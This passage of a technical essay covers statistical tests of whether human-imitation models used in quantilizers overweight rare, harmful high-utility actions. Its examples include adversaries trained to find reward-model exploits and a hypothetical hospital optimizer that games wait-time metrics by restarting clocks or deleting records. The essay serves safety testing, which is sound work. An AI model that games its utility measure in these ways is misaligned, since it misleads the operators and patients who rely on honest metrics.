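p^(α−2) × ∫ (t − p)(t + ε)^(−α) dt, with t running from p to p̂.

The small constant ε keeps the penalty finite when the estimate is zero. The factor in front makes the penalty for a tenfold error about the same for a common event as for a rare one. Raising α increases the penalty for underestimates. The penalties below assume ε is close to zero.

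| α | Tenfold underestimate | Tenfold overestimate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2.96 | 2.96 | 1 |
| 2 | 6.70 | 1.40 | 4.8 |
| 2.5 | 16.1 | 0.72 | 22 |

The middle row is Wu and Hilton's loss. An imitator test calls for an α above 1.5.

Parulekar and Liu used the rule to compare Wu and Hilton's methods with a new form of splitting, on the same small models and random inputs. Their method fits a distribution to the model's activations and moves samples through it, level by level, towards the region where the target token becomes the top prediction. Importance sampling often estimated a probability of zero for the rarest tokens. The better extrapolation method overestimated probabilities, especially for the rarest tokens. Splitting was less biased, but its errors varied more from token to token.

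The ranking depended on α. At α = 1.5, splitting was best on the one-layer and four-layer models and about level with extrapolation on the two-layer model. At α = 2, extrapolation did better than splitting because its errors were overestimates, which were penalized less. A method that errs high may be the better choice for a first pass over an imitator, provided that someone checks its findings.

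This splitting method needs the same changes as Wu and Hilton's before it can test an imitator, since it too estimates the chance of one token over random inputs. The activations it samples also may not correspond to any real text, so it could report a behaviour that the imitator can't produce. Splitting on finished plans, as in the backlog example, avoids this because the imitator writes every plan.

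### Training an adversary

The most compute-intensive search trains a second model to find the errors. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, did this for the optimizer's learned utility function rather than its imitator. They looked for bad answers that a target reward model scored highly, using a low score from another reward model as a proxy for a bad answer.

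They trained a language model, the adversary, by RL to write such answers. If the target's score R₁ was above its average for ordinary answers to the same prompt, the adversary's reward was R₁ − λR₂, where R₂ is the other model's score and λ was between 8 and 12. Otherwise its reward was much lower. The researchers kept only the answers on which the two models disagreed unusually strongly compared with ordinary answers.

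In an artificial setting, a large reward model supplied the true scores, and the target and its counterpart differed only in the order of their training data. The researchers counted an attack as a success if the target scored an answer above average but the answer's true score was about two standard deviations below average. The adversary succeeded on all 128 test prompts. The researchers also tried ordinary overoptimization, training a model against the target for three times the best number of steps. This succeeded on 1.3%, so running an optimizer for longer was a poor way to find the worst errors, at least in this setting.

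They also attacked three leading reward models and asked people to judge 50 answers for each. The attacks succeeded 100%, 83% and 79% of the time, compared with 18% to 24% for overoptimization. One model rewarded answers that repeated the prompt, another did not penalize gibberish in the middle of a long text, and the third gave high scores to answers without punctuation. Attacks on one model rarely worked on another, which suggests that testers would have to run a new search for each imitator.

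No attack succeeded without the requirement for a high target score. A search for imitator errors would similarly need to require high utility, because otherwise an adversary could collect random strings of tokens, which language models overweight enormously but no optimizer would seek.

Bukharin and colleagues then added about 1,000 of the bad answers to the training data, marked as worse than ordinary ones. After two rounds, their search stopped finding such answers. Policies trained against the repaired reward model kept improving for two to three times as many steps as before. Yet the repair raised the reward model's score on a standard benchmark only from 83.3% to 84.0%, so the benchmark alone would hardly have revealed either the flaw or the improvement. The procedure took 672 GPU-hours, three times as many as ordinary training.

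Steering an existing model as it writes takes less compute than training a new one. In *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2025) start with a model that tends to write bad answers. At each step they take its most probable next tokens and choose among them mainly by the reward model's score, which usually produces a bad answer with a high score. They do the reverse to find good answers with low scores. Their method beat searches that ignored the reward model at finding these good answers, and did about as well as those searches at finding the bad ones. A tester could likewise choose among an imitator's likely next tokens according to U to get high-utility plans made of individually plausible steps.

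Both searches find examples of S but don't give M(S). However, Wu and Hilton point out that any method of finding failures can serve as a proposal for importance sampling, if the tester can compute the probability ratios. An adversary that is a language model meets this condition, so the tester can use its draws to estimate how much probability the imitator gives to the behaviour the adversary found. The estimate should come from fresh draws, because a search that keeps the highest values favours those that are high by chance.

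### Comparing two imitators

In theory, disagreement can be used in the same way to test imitators. A tester trains two imitators on human records and looks for high-utility behaviours to which the first gives much more probability than the second. If the first gives S a probability of 0.001 and the second 0.00001, at least one of them is wrong by a factor of ten or more, whatever people really do. As with the reworded memos, the tester needs no more human data to see this, but can't tell from the disagreement alone which imitator is wrong.

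Small disagreements between reward models are probably noise. Bukharin and colleagues found almost no correlation (−0.05) between their reward models' disagreement and answer quality on ordinary answers, but a correlation of −0.70 on the adversary's answers, where disagreements were much larger.

This comparison can't detect a mistake that both imitators make. If both assign a probability of 0.001 to wiping the log and no manager ever does it, their agreement hides the error. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge the same limit for reward models, since their search misses a bad answer that all the models overrate. Measurements showed a common error in the translation models that shared a single end-of-sentence marker. They all overweighted the empty translation, so comparing two of them would probably not have revealed the problem.

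Using different architectures, training methods and starting models should make shared errors less common. Using different human data is riskier because two groups of managers may really behave differently, in which case even accurate imitators would disagree. Disagreement is a good way to find actions that may be overweighted, but imitators can also agree on an overweighted action, because log-loss only weakly penalizes any imitator trained with it for putting probability on things people never do.

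### Forecasting from small tests

All these searches cover far fewer situations than a deployed system will encounter. Jones and colleagues tried to extrapolate from a small test to a larger number of situations. For each prompt in the test, they measured the probability that a model would show some unwanted behaviour, then used the ten highest values to forecast the highest value in a much larger set of prompts.

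The forecast relies on the tendency of −ln of the highest probabilities to fall as a power of the number of prompts. As an invented example, suppose an imitator's M(S) is at least 6 in a million in the top 1% of situations and at least 1.2 in 10,000 in the top 0.1%. The values of −ln M(S) are then about 12 and 9, so a tenfold increase in rarity multiplies the value by 0.75. Two more tenfold increases give 9 × 0.75 × 0.75, or about 5.1. The forecast M(S) for the worst of 100,000 situations is therefore about 0.6%. In that situation, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 could pick S about 63% of the time.

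When Jones and colleagues forecast from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86% of their forecasts for misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value, compared with 72% across all the sizes they tried. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, which implies that the forecasts outside the tenfold range missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the transformed values. Overestimating is the safer error in a safety test, but about a third of the forecasts would still have made the model look safer than it was.

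Most of these figures concern the probability of one exact output. In a smaller experiment with sampled answers, the forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether the highest probability would exceed one half. All the experiments drew the test prompts and the later prompts from the same source. An imitator may not keep facing the same kinds of situations, because an optimizer that acts on a hospital changes the situations the hospital's managers face next.

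Jones and colleagues compare forecasting with using optimization to search directly for bad behaviour. A search can find behaviours too rare to ever occur in practice, and it can miss others by looking in the wrong place or getting stuck. Forecasting avoids the first problem but only works for a behaviour someone has already named. With a limited optimizer downstream, a behaviour counts as too rare to occur only if it is still too rare after optimization.

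## Measuring how often people take the actions found

A search gives the tester a list of suspect behaviours and the imitator's probability M(S) for each. The overweighting ratio is M(S)/H(S), so the tester also needs the human frequency H(S). The tester can sample another million plans from the imitator overnight, but can't sample from people that way. H(S) has to be estimated from what some people did, mostly in situations that arose only once.

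### The 3/n rule

The simplest method is to read records of human decisions and count. Suppose a tester reads n independent decisions and finds no instance of S. If people do S with frequency h, the chance of finding none is (1 − h)^n, or about e^(−nh), which falls to 5% when nh reaches 3. So, with 95% confidence,

H(S) ≤ 3/n.

To show that the imitator overweights S by a factor of at least r, the tester needs this limit to be no higher than M(S)/r, which means

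n ≥ 3r/M(S).

If the imitator gives wiping the arrivals log a probability of 0.001, showing a tenfold error takes 30,000 human decisions without a single wipe.

| Imitator's probability M(S) | Decisions to show any overweighting | To show twofold | To show tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 3,000 | 6,000 | 30,000 |
| 0.0001 | 30,000 | 60,000 | 300,000 |
| 0.000001 | 3 million | 6 million | 30 million |

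The lower rows matter most because an optimizer can exploit probabilities of 0.0001 or less. With a KL budget of 20 nats, it can exploit a probability of two in a billion, and showing a tenfold error at that level would take about 15 billion decisions.

These figures assume the count stays at zero. A single wipe raises the upper limit from 3/n to 4.7/n, so 30,000 decisions would then be enough to show only a sixfold error. If the imitator is right, the same records should contain about 30 wipes. Finding 30 supports a human frequency of at least 0.0007, which would mean the imitator overweights wipes by a factor of at most about 1.4.

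A tester can easily treat decisions as independent when they aren't. Suppose the 30,000 decisions come from 300 managers, and each manager either would or wouldn't wipe a log. The tester then has only 300 independent observations, and the limit on the share of managers who would do it is 1%, ten times the imitator's figure. Managers who wipe a log may also hide it. If the records reveal only one wipe in five, the tester needs five times as many decisions.

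A tester can check many suspects against the same records. To hold 95% confidence across 200 suspects at once, the 3 in the rule becomes ln(200/0.05), or about 8.3, so the same upper bound requires about 2.8 times as many records as it would for one suspect. But the tester has to define the suspects before looking at those records, because otherwise some may be on the list only because they are absent from the records.

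### Which decisions to count together

Situations in a hospital never repeat exactly, so the records hold one decision per situation. Wang, Chen and Wen (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation and Optimization of LLM-Based Social Simulation*, see this as the root difficulty in judging simulated people. They calculate that the number of repeated observations per situation needed just to rank models reliably grows as K^(2s), where K is the number of options and s runs from 0, when everyone does the same thing, to 1, when all options are equally likely. With ten options and s = 1, that is on the order of 100 repeats.

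The tester can get around this by computing M(S) for each recorded situation and summing the results, which gives the total number of instances the imitator predicts. If it predicts 30 and people produced none, it overweights S at least tenfold on average over those situations. This method can still miss an error confined to a few situations. If M(S) is 0.001 on one unusual morning and averages 0.00001 across 30,000 recorded mornings, the imitator predicts only 0.3 instances in the records, so finding none tells the tester very little.

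The alternative is to pool only situations that resemble the unusual one. Wang, Chen and Wen do this when training their model, using answers from nearby situations in place of repeated answers to the same one. On a set of survey questions, the model's KL divergence from people's answer probabilities was 77.6% lower than with ordinary fine-tuning. But close neighbours are scarce, because if situations vary along ten dimensions, halving the radius of the neighbourhood leaves about a thousandth of the data.

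A wide neighbourhood can even reverse the result. Suppose that 300 of 30,000 mornings come just before an audit, and that managers wipe the log on 1% of those mornings and never on the others. The pooled human frequency is 0.0001. An imitator that gives wiping a probability of 0.001 on a morning before an audit then seems to overweight it tenfold, but the human frequency on those mornings is 0.01, so the imitator actually underweights it tenfold.

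The records may omit some of the relevant circumstances. *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a car that brakes for an obstacle hidden from the recording vehicle. The log records the stop but not its cause, so an imitator trained on it may learn to stop for no reason. How often the imitator stops could match the log exactly and still be wrong for drivers who can see that the road is clear.

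The tester must group actions as well as situations, and must sort the human's and the imitator's actions by the same rule. Automatic sorting is risky when the behaviour is rare. If a classifier mislabels one ordinary decision in a thousand as log-wiping, it will flag about 30 wipes in 30,000 human decisions even if nobody wiped a log. An imitator with M(S) = 0.001 predicts the same number, so it would pass the test despite being wrong. Someone should read the flagged decisions to check that they are log-wiping.

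Chess moves fall into natural groups, and records of games are plentiful. *Modeling the Centaur* (2024) paired Maia, an imitator of human players, with a strong engine called Leela. This pairing could lead to positions unlike those Maia had trained on, so the paper tested whether Maia still played like a person by comparing how often each program recommended types of move such as captures, checks and retreats. Maia still showed most of the human habits tested for, but not the habit of avoiding retreats, which it recommended at least as often as Leela did. The test is relevant because an optimizer would also lead an imitator into unfamiliar positions, but it compares Maia with an engine, not with people facing the same board.

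The newer *Chessformer* (2026) measures how often its imitator, Maia-3, predicts the move played in 884,049 positions from human games. The same positions could be used to test for overweighting. If Maia-3's probabilities implied that some kind of move occurs once in 30,000 positions, and no player in the test set ever made it, Maia-3 would be overestimating its frequency roughly tenfold, ignoring the dependence between moves in one game. However, the test set leaves out play after either player's clock has dropped below 30 seconds, when people probably make many of their strangest moves.

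### Drivers and crash records

Driving research has gone furthest in comparing an imitator with the real frequency of a rare, harmful event, because police record crashes. In *Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism* (2023), Yan, Zou and colleagues trained an imitator on vehicle tracks from a two-lane roundabout in Ann Arbor, Michigan, where drivers crash 1.21 times per 10,000 km. The imitator handled normal driving well but crashed unrealistically often, because its training data came overwhelmingly from safe driving. A model can therefore look accurate on everyday measures and still overweight a harmful event.

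To correct it, they added a component that detects an impending crash and either allows it, with a probability tuned to the crash statistics, or moves the vehicles apart. Over about 15,000 simulated hours, the corrected simulator crashed 1.25 times per 10,000 km. That agreement comes mostly from the tuning rather than from successful prediction. Crash severity and the distances between cars in near misses, which they don't name as tuning targets, were also close to the real figures.

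Pooling would also mislead a tester at the roundabout, where the crash rate is roughly 200 times the average of about one per million miles that Yan and colleagues cite for human drivers. If the tester used the national average as H, a perfect imitator would appear to crash roughly 200 times too often.

Later simulators from the same line of work also fit the crash rate directly. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) starts with driver models that never crash, adds human errors such as inattention, and sets the probabilities of those errors from five years of Michigan crash data. A 2026 follow-up, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, states the assumption behind the fit, that crashes caused by an error rise in proportion to how often drivers make it. Without such fitting, simulated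 people still crash too often. The pedestrians in *A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations* (2026) collided with vehicles in 7.5% of 10,000 episodes, far below the 23.3% for the default pedestrians in CARLA, a widely used simulator, but still above real rates.

In *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) object to correcting crash rates afterwards and try to model rare behaviour accurately from ordinary driving data. Their network predicts each car's next acceleration and a standard deviation, and they study the prediction errors. Driver models commonly assume that these errors follow a bell curve. Across their data sets, errors of more than five standard deviations were on average about 71,000 times as frequent as the bell curve implied, and 0.88 times as frequent as implied by a power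 law, which has fatter tails. Yet the KL divergence, which scores the whole distribution, differed only about twofold, at 0.423 for the bell curve and 0.198 for the power law.

A fitted curve like this could estimate how often people take actions too rare to count. But a standard bell curve puts about 0.00006% of cases beyond five standard deviations, so if that was the baseline, a ratio of 71,000 means about 4% of real accelerations fell there. Behaviour that common can be counted directly, and a curve that fits it well is weak evidence about how often people take one-in-a-million actions. Their simulations provide stronger support because they produced crash rates in line with real statistics without a later correction.

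More flexible models don't necessarily predict extremes better. *On Learning the Tail Quantiles of Driving Behavior Distributions* (Tee, De Candido and colleagues, 2023) compared several models on German motorway data. The one that best predicted the median acceleration had 3.4 times the loss of a plain bell-curve model when predicting the level that 99.9% of accelerations stay below. The paper concentrates on levels around 99% because there is too little data at more extreme ones.

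### Putting fresh people in the situation

When no register exists, the tester can recruit people and give them the situation that the search found. At 15 minutes per decision, 30,000 decisions would take 7,500 hours of managers' time. The tester can use the same answers for every suspect in that situation, and can stop early because, if the imitator's probability of 0.001 is right, the first 3,000 decisions have a 95% chance of including at least one wipe.

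Participants have to write their own plans, because listing "wipe the log" as an option would suggest it to them. They also know that someone is watching and that the log isn't real, and either could change how often they choose to wipe it.

When a plan has many steps, a tester may need fewer decisions if they measure the steps separately and multiply the rates, much like the splitting methods for models. Suppose one manager in 100 opens the log's administration page. If the tester places 1,000 other managers at that page and none deletes anything, the upper limit on the deletion rate is 0.3% there and about 0.003% for the whole behaviour. Reaching the 0.003% limit directly would take 100,000 decisions. But managers who open the page on their own are probably more likely to delete something than managers an experimenter puts there, so the multiplied limit may be too low.

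Existing experiments on human choice have many participants but few per situation. *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2024) used human data on 9,831 choices between two gambles, each answered by at least 15 people. If 15 people all reject an option, that shows only that fewer than about 18% of people would take it. Samples of this size are enough for studying broad tendencies. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step about what a person would choose, its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with the gamble of higher expected value. The correlation for people's real choices was 0.48. GPT-4o came closer to the human data when it was asked to predict monkeys' choices instead.

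An imitator with this fault overweights the highest-scoring actions, which are the ones an optimizer will seek. If 5% of people take the better gamble and the imitator assigns it a probability of 95%, the overweighting ratio is 95/5 = 19.

Later work shows that the direction of the error varies with the task. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) find that newer and larger models behave more like people on questions of preference, but often answer rationally where people hold biased beliefs. *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?* (2025) finds that two OpenAI models predicted more caution in lotteries than real participants showed. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) reviews 15 comparisons in strategic games and finds that models are generally fairer, more cooperative or closer to game theory's equilibrium than people.

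Most of these were general chat models, whereas a serious imitator would train on human decisions, which does improve predictions. *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments* (2025) used 2.9 million responses from 210 experiments to train a model that came 13% closer than GPT-4o to the human distributions. In *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour*, Ye, Huo and colleagues (2026) predicted the effects in held-out experiments with an average error of 0.22 standard deviations, compared with at least 1.25 for general models. Because individual answers were rarely public, they trained on invented respondents whose answers matched the published averages and spreads. An average and a spread don't determine how many people in a thousand gave the strangest answer.

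*BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) compared 20 models with people in economic games and personality surveys. The leading general-purpose models showed only 53% to 70% of the human spread, while Centaur, a model trained on psychology experiments, showed 93%. The paper scored whole distributions by Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability has to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other. Averaged across tasks, the best score was still 4.6 times the distance that sampling noise alone would produce.

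Such a benchmark would miss the errors that matter to a quantilizer. Moving 0.001 of the probability from one end of a 0-to-100 scale to the other changes the distance by at most 0.1, while sampling noise contributes 1.1 and 1.5 on two of the game tasks that use that scale. Models with equal scores on familiar tasks may also behave differently on other tasks. In *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026), fourteen models of different sizes, trained on 10.7 million human choices, performed almost equally well on new participants in the same experiments, but the larger models did clearly better on new kinds of task.

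### Training a classifier to find the ratio

A classifier can estimate the ratio without anyone naming S first. The tester screens N_M draws from the imitator and N_H human decisions, keeps the actions above the optimizer's cut-off, and trains a model to tell which source each came from. Let s(a) be the classifier's probability that action a came from the imitator. The pooled data should contain N_M × M(a) copies of a from the imitator and N_H × H(a) from people, so an ideal classifier's odds, s/(1 − s), are the ratio of those two numbers. Rearranging gives

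M(a)/H(a) = [s(a)/(1 − s(a))] × (N_H/N_M).

With a million imitator draws and 100,000 human decisions, a classifier score of 0.999 for log-wiping means odds of 999 and an overweighting ratio of about 100. A score of 0.99 would give a ratio of about 10, and 0.9999 would give about 1,000. All three scores are close to 1, but the small differences between them change the estimated ratio by up to a factor of 100.

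The data can't settle those differences when human examples are missing. If M(S) is 0.001 and no manager wipes the log, the classifier is trained on 1,000 wipes from the imitator and none from people. Its training loss keeps falling as s approaches 1, so the final score depends on when training stops and on any penalty for overconfidence. By the 3/n rule, 100,000 managers' decisions without a wipe support a ratio of at least 33. If the classifier gives a ratio of 5,000, it has extrapolated from other actions, though that estimate may be correct.

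The shortage affects ordinary high-utility actions as well. If half a percent of human decisions clear the cut-off, the classifier has 500 human examples to learn from. A common rule of thumb for regression is to have ten examples of the rarer class per parameter. That would allow 50 parameters, far fewer than a text classifier has. The classifier may also learn the wrong distinction. If the imitator never makes typing errors, the classifier can tell its plans from human ones by spelling and give every imitator plan a high score, including the sensible ones. Reducing each plan to a one-line description in a standard style would remove some of these clues.

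Yan and colleagues trained their driving imitator alongside such a classifier, which learned to tell real vehicle tracks from simulated ones, and used it to make the imitator's tracks more like the real ones. The imitator still needed the separate correction for crashes. Classifier scores are better suited to deciding which suspect actions to count first.

### Asking people what is plausible

People share the bias that Liu, Geng and colleagues found in language models, which is to assume that others act more rationally than they do. Asking people whether a manager would carry out a suspect plan is therefore less reliable than measuring how often managers do, though it would be far cheaper. In a second experiment, Liu, Geng and colleagues gave models 47 choices that someone had made among sets of objects and asked what the person must prefer. GPT-4o's inferences had a correlation of 0.97 with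 those that people drew from the same choices, and both resembled inferences that assume a rational chooser. The researchers warn that a system which acts rationally can therefore seem human without behaving as humans do. A judge with this bias will tend to approve an efficient plan that hardly anyone would carry out, and a search for high-utility actions turns up many efficient plans.

Plausibility judges may also be poor at estimating very small frequencies. Psychologists have long known that people gamble on small chances of a gain and avoid small chances of a loss, as if they gave small probabilities too much weight. But participants in those experiments were told the probability, whereas a plausibility judge has to estimate it. None of the studies above tested whether people can distinguish a behaviour that occurs once in 1,000 decisions from one that occurs once in 100,000, as the test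 requires. A tester could check this by including behaviours whose frequency is known from records and scoring the judges' estimates for them.

People can also estimate how likely they are to take an action themselves. For their survey data, Wang, Chen and Wen asked 193 people to divide balls among the possible answers to each of 100 questions, according to how likely they were to give each answer. With 100 balls, the smallest nonzero probability a person could express would be 1%. A manager who would wipe a log also has good reason not to admit it. Judgements like these can add to the list of suspected behaviours or help to sort plans into groups, but they can't replace counting how often people take the action.

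### Rehearsing on a known distribution

All of these methods could be wrong without anyone noticing, because the true H(S) is never observed. A rehearsal replaces people with a language model, the teacher, whose probabilities the tester can compute. LeBrun and colleagues used this design to measure distortions in small models. The tester has the teacher write a large set of plans, trains an imitator on them, and searches for high-utility plans that the imitator overweights. The tester can compute both models' probabilities for any single text, and can sample either model as often as necessary to estimate the probability of a whole behaviour. The tester can also compute the reversed coverage profile, which is impossible for people, as a simple average over the imitator's samples.

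This lets the tester score the testing methods themselves. The tester can set aside 30,000 teacher plans in place of the human records, apply the 3/n rule and the classifier to them, and compare the results with the true ratio. The tester can also count how many of the imitator's large errors the search missed.

A language model gives every text some probability, so an unmodified teacher has no equivalent of actions people never take. The tester can create one by discarding every teacher plan that wipes a log. The teacher's probability of wiping a log is then exactly zero, and the probability of every other plan is multiplied by the same known factor, 1/(1 − T(S)), where T(S) is the teacher's original probability of wiping a log. Any probability the imitator gives to wiping a log is an error of known size.

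Yan and colleagues ran a rehearsal of this kind for traffic. They treated SUMO, a simulator whose drivers follow hand-written rules, as the real world and trained their imitator on its vehicle tracks at an intersection and a roundabout. They then ran the imitator for about 100 hours, and its speeds, distances and near misses closely matched SUMO's. They reported no comparison of crash rates for this experiment, so it doesn't show whether the method would reproduce the frequency of the rarest events.

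The size of the errors in a rehearsal is a poor guide to their size with people. A teacher built from the same kind of network as the imitator may be unusually easy to imitate. Human records also have gaps because people work with colleagues, have habits that predate the records and may have reason to hide what they do. A rehearsal leaves out these gaps, which cause some of the worst miscounts. A failed rehearsal is more informative, because if a search can't find a log-wiping error that the tester knows is there, with unlimited draws from both models, there is little reason to trust it when the human data is a few thousand incomplete records.

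## One test worked through, and how its result can mislead

No one has published a complete test of this kind, so this example uses invented figures. A hospital group wants to run a quantilizer with q = 0.01 on an imitator of emergency-department managers. U is again the number of minutes a plan takes off the average recorded wait. For a typical busy week, the tester draws 100,000 plans from the imitator, ranks them by U and reads the top 1,000, the plans the quantilizer would choose from.

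In 300 of these plans, staff close each waiting patient's record every hour and open a new one, which restarts the clock without getting anyone to a doctor sooner. No plan below the cut-off does this. The tester then checks 30,000 decisions that real managers made in comparable weeks, none of them used in training the imitator or in the search. The managers restarted the clock in 3 of these decisions.

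| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Imitator's probability, M | 300 ÷ 100,000 | 0.003 |
| How often the quantilizer restarts the clock | 0.003 ÷ 0.01 | 30% |
| Human frequency, H | 3 ÷ 30,000 | 0.0001 |
| Overweighting ratio, r | 0.003 ÷ 0.0001 | 30 |
| Most that a perfect imitator would allow | 0.0001 ÷ 0.01 | 1% |
| Least that the error adds to held-out loss | 0.0001 × (30 − 1 − ln 30) | 0.0026 nats |

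The ratio of 30 depends on only three human decisions, so it could easily be several times too high or too low. McMaster University's *Confidence Intervals for the Mean of a Poisson Distribution* gives exact 95% limits for the true average of a rare event, which are 0.62 and 8.77 for a count of 3. Dividing by 30,000 puts the human frequency between 0.00002 and 0.00029, and so the ratio between about 10 and 145. The imitator's count of 300 also has some sampling error, but allowing for it only reduces the ratio's lower limit from 10 to 9. Even at the highest human frequency in this range, a perfect imitator would have restarted the clock at most 2.9% of the time, compared with 30%.

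The error would be almost invisible in the held-out score. If losses vary between actions with a standard deviation of 20 nats, as in the earlier example, the average over 30,000 decisions has a standard error of 0.12 nats, which is 45 times the size of the error. But the same 30,000 decisions expose the problem if the tester knows to count clock restarts. There would be about 90 if the imitator were right.

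The interval is too narrow if many of the decisions came from the same managers. Makin and Orban de Xivry (2019), in *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for*, call this mistake "inflating the units of analysis". Suppose 300 managers made 100 decisions each, and one manager made all three restarts. The tester has seen one such manager in 300, and the exact upper limit for a count of 1 is 5.57. If 5.57 managers in every 300 restarted the clock three times each, the human frequency would be 0.00056 and the ratio only 5.4. The imitator still fails, but by much less than in the first calculation.

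### False alarms

A search for overweighted behaviours will also pick up some that look overweighted by chance. Suppose the imitator gives exactly the right probability, 0.00002, to each of 1,000 behaviours. Each should appear twice on average in 100,000 draws from the imitator, but about 17 of them will appear six times or more. A tester who lists those 17 and compares their counts with the true human frequency will conclude that the imitator overweights each of them about threefold. In a fresh set of 100,000 draws, those 17 will average about two appearances each.

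This winner's curse also affects AI benchmarks. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) studied the ranking of 173 systems on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks. They estimate that luck added 0.9 percentage points to the leaders' score of 79.2%. Of the 13 increases in the top score during 2025, 7 were smaller than 0.9 points.

The effect is larger when the sample is small and the selection is repeated. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) had language models rewrite their own instructions and keep any rewrite that scored better on a small set of questions. The final score overstated accuracy on new questions by 13 to 20 points with 16 questions, and by 1 to 5 points with 256. Scoring the first and last instructions on 64 questions that the process had never used removed the average bias in the reported gain, but individual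 estimates were still off by about 6 points.

So the tester needs new draws from the imitator and human decisions that the tester didn't use to choose the suspect behaviours. Chance is very unlikely to explain the 300 clock-restarting plans, since another 100,000 draws would very probably contain between 250 and 350 of them. Chance is more likely to have distorted the human count. If the tester had noticed the behaviour partly because the first batch of human records contained so few examples, a second batch would probably contain more.

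The fresh sample has to come from people. A tester who is short of records might train a second imitator on separate data and use its probabilities in place of human frequencies. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) shows how a similar shortcut fails, in which someone uses one model to choose a policy and a second model, trained on different data, to estimate the policy's benefit. This removes the bias from random noise in the data, but not the bias from errors that both models share. In the paper's simulation of matching refugees to cities, no assignment could improve on a random one, yet model-based evaluation still showed employment gains of around 60%.

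In one of their mathematical examples, the models are accurate on held-out data, stable and well calibrated, and belong to a family that includes the true process. They still have small errors where data is scarce, and an optimizer moves decisions towards those errors. For data from randomized trials, Bastani and colleagues recommend an alternative that uses only cases where the past decision happened to match the new policy. This is close to counting how often people took a suspect action, and it also needs a lot of data.

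A tester can also go wrong by testing the imitator's rate and the human rate separately. Suppose a behaviour appears 8 times in 100,000 imitator draws and never in 30,000 human decisions. The imitator's rate is clearly above zero and the human rate may be zero, so the imitator seems to overweight the behaviour. But if people had the same rate as the imitator, 30,000 decisions would contain 2.4 examples on average, and none at all 9% of the time. Makin and Orban de Xivry describe separate testing as a very common error, and the remedy is to compare the two rates directly.

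They also point out that at the usual threshold, 5% of tests give a significant result when there is nothing to find. If a search lists 200 suspect actions and the imitator's probabilities are right for all of them, about ten will still appear overweighted. The Bonferroni correction, used earlier to adjust the 3/n rule, divides the 5% by the number of tests. At that stricter standard, three restarts in 30,000 decisions are compatible with a human frequency of up to about 0.0005, so the ratio for clock-restarting is at least 6 and the test still flags it as overweighted.

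Weaker alarms often won't hold up after the correction. If the imitator gives some other behaviour a probability of 0.0003 and no manager does it in 30,000 decisions, the uncorrected test shows overweighting by a factor of at least 3, but the corrected test shows only a factor of at least 1.1. The behaviour may well be heavily overweighted, so the tester needs more human records before deciding.

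Rare human excellence can also look like an error by the imitator. Suppose one manager in 100 is outstanding, and in 30% of busy weeks such a manager posts a senior doctor at the entrance to treat simple cases on the spot. The plan's true frequency is then 0.003, and suppose the imitator assigns it exactly that probability. A sample of 300 managers has a 5% chance of including no outstanding ones. Their 30,000 decisions would then contain no example of the plan, and the 3/n rule would put its frequency at no more than 0.0001, so the imitator's correct probability would look at least 30 times too high.

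This risk is greatest for high-utility actions, because U ranks both excellent and deceptive plans highly. It also depends on whom the imitator is supposed to imitate. *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, a forum post by Adam Jermyn, suggests building a quantilizer on a language model and prompting it to write as a good and extremely capable person. A tester who compared that model with ordinary managers would find that it overweights things they rarely accomplish. The tester should instead compare it with extremely capable managers, who have left far fewer records.

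Even real overweighting does no damage if the action is harmless, so someone still has to read the plan and judge it.

### False passes

A test can also miss an error because the system changes afterward. Suppose the imitator gives a total probability of 0.00002 to plans that delete the records of the longest waits, and these plans outrank all others. The tester's 100,000 draws would contain two such plans on average and have a 14% chance of containing none. With q = 0.01, the quantilizer would delete records once in 500 decisions. If the operators later lower q to 0.0001 to get better plans, it would delete them once in 5.

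*Quantilizers and Generative Models* argues that quantilizing takes a lot of computation for the small amount of optimization it provides, and so may not be able to compete with using a larger model. At q = 0.01, each answer takes about 100 draws and selecting among them provides about 6.6 bits of optimization, the base-2 logarithm of 100. Operators who want more may well be tempted to train the imitator by reinforcement learning instead, and then ranking 100,000 ordinary draws no longer reproduces what the deployed optimizer does.

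A deployed quantilizer may not draw from the imitator that was tested. Carey built quantilizers by training networks on only the highest-scoring human demonstrations. For pinball, the top tenth of the 380 recorded human games was 38 games. A network trained on so few games can make mistakes that an imitator trained on all 380 doesn't. Carey's results also depart from the theory. Pinball was the only one of the three games where the guarantee applied, yet the quantilizers did somewhat worse there than plain imitation, and they did best in a game where the guarantee didn't apply. A tester therefore has to examine the deployed network as well as the imitator.

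A change of utility function has a similar effect. Suppose the imitator gives a probability of 0.002 to plans that send walk-in patients to a neighbouring hospital, though managers almost never do this. If U is the recorded wait, these plans might rank just below the top 1%, so the tester would never see them. If the hospital later adds the cost of treatment to U, they might all move into the top 1%, and the quantilizer would choose one 20% of the time. After every change, the tester should at least rank the 100,000 saved plans again under the new utility function, which requires no new draws.

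The worked test used a typical busy week, so a pass is little evidence of how the imitation model will do in unfamiliar ones. The quantilizer might also have to act during a cyberattack that has shut down the records system, for example. Unprecedented events like this are harder to prepare for. Cohen and colleagues, whose theorem concerns such events, point out that developers of self-driving cars keep meeting unprecedented road conditions despite having enormous data sets.

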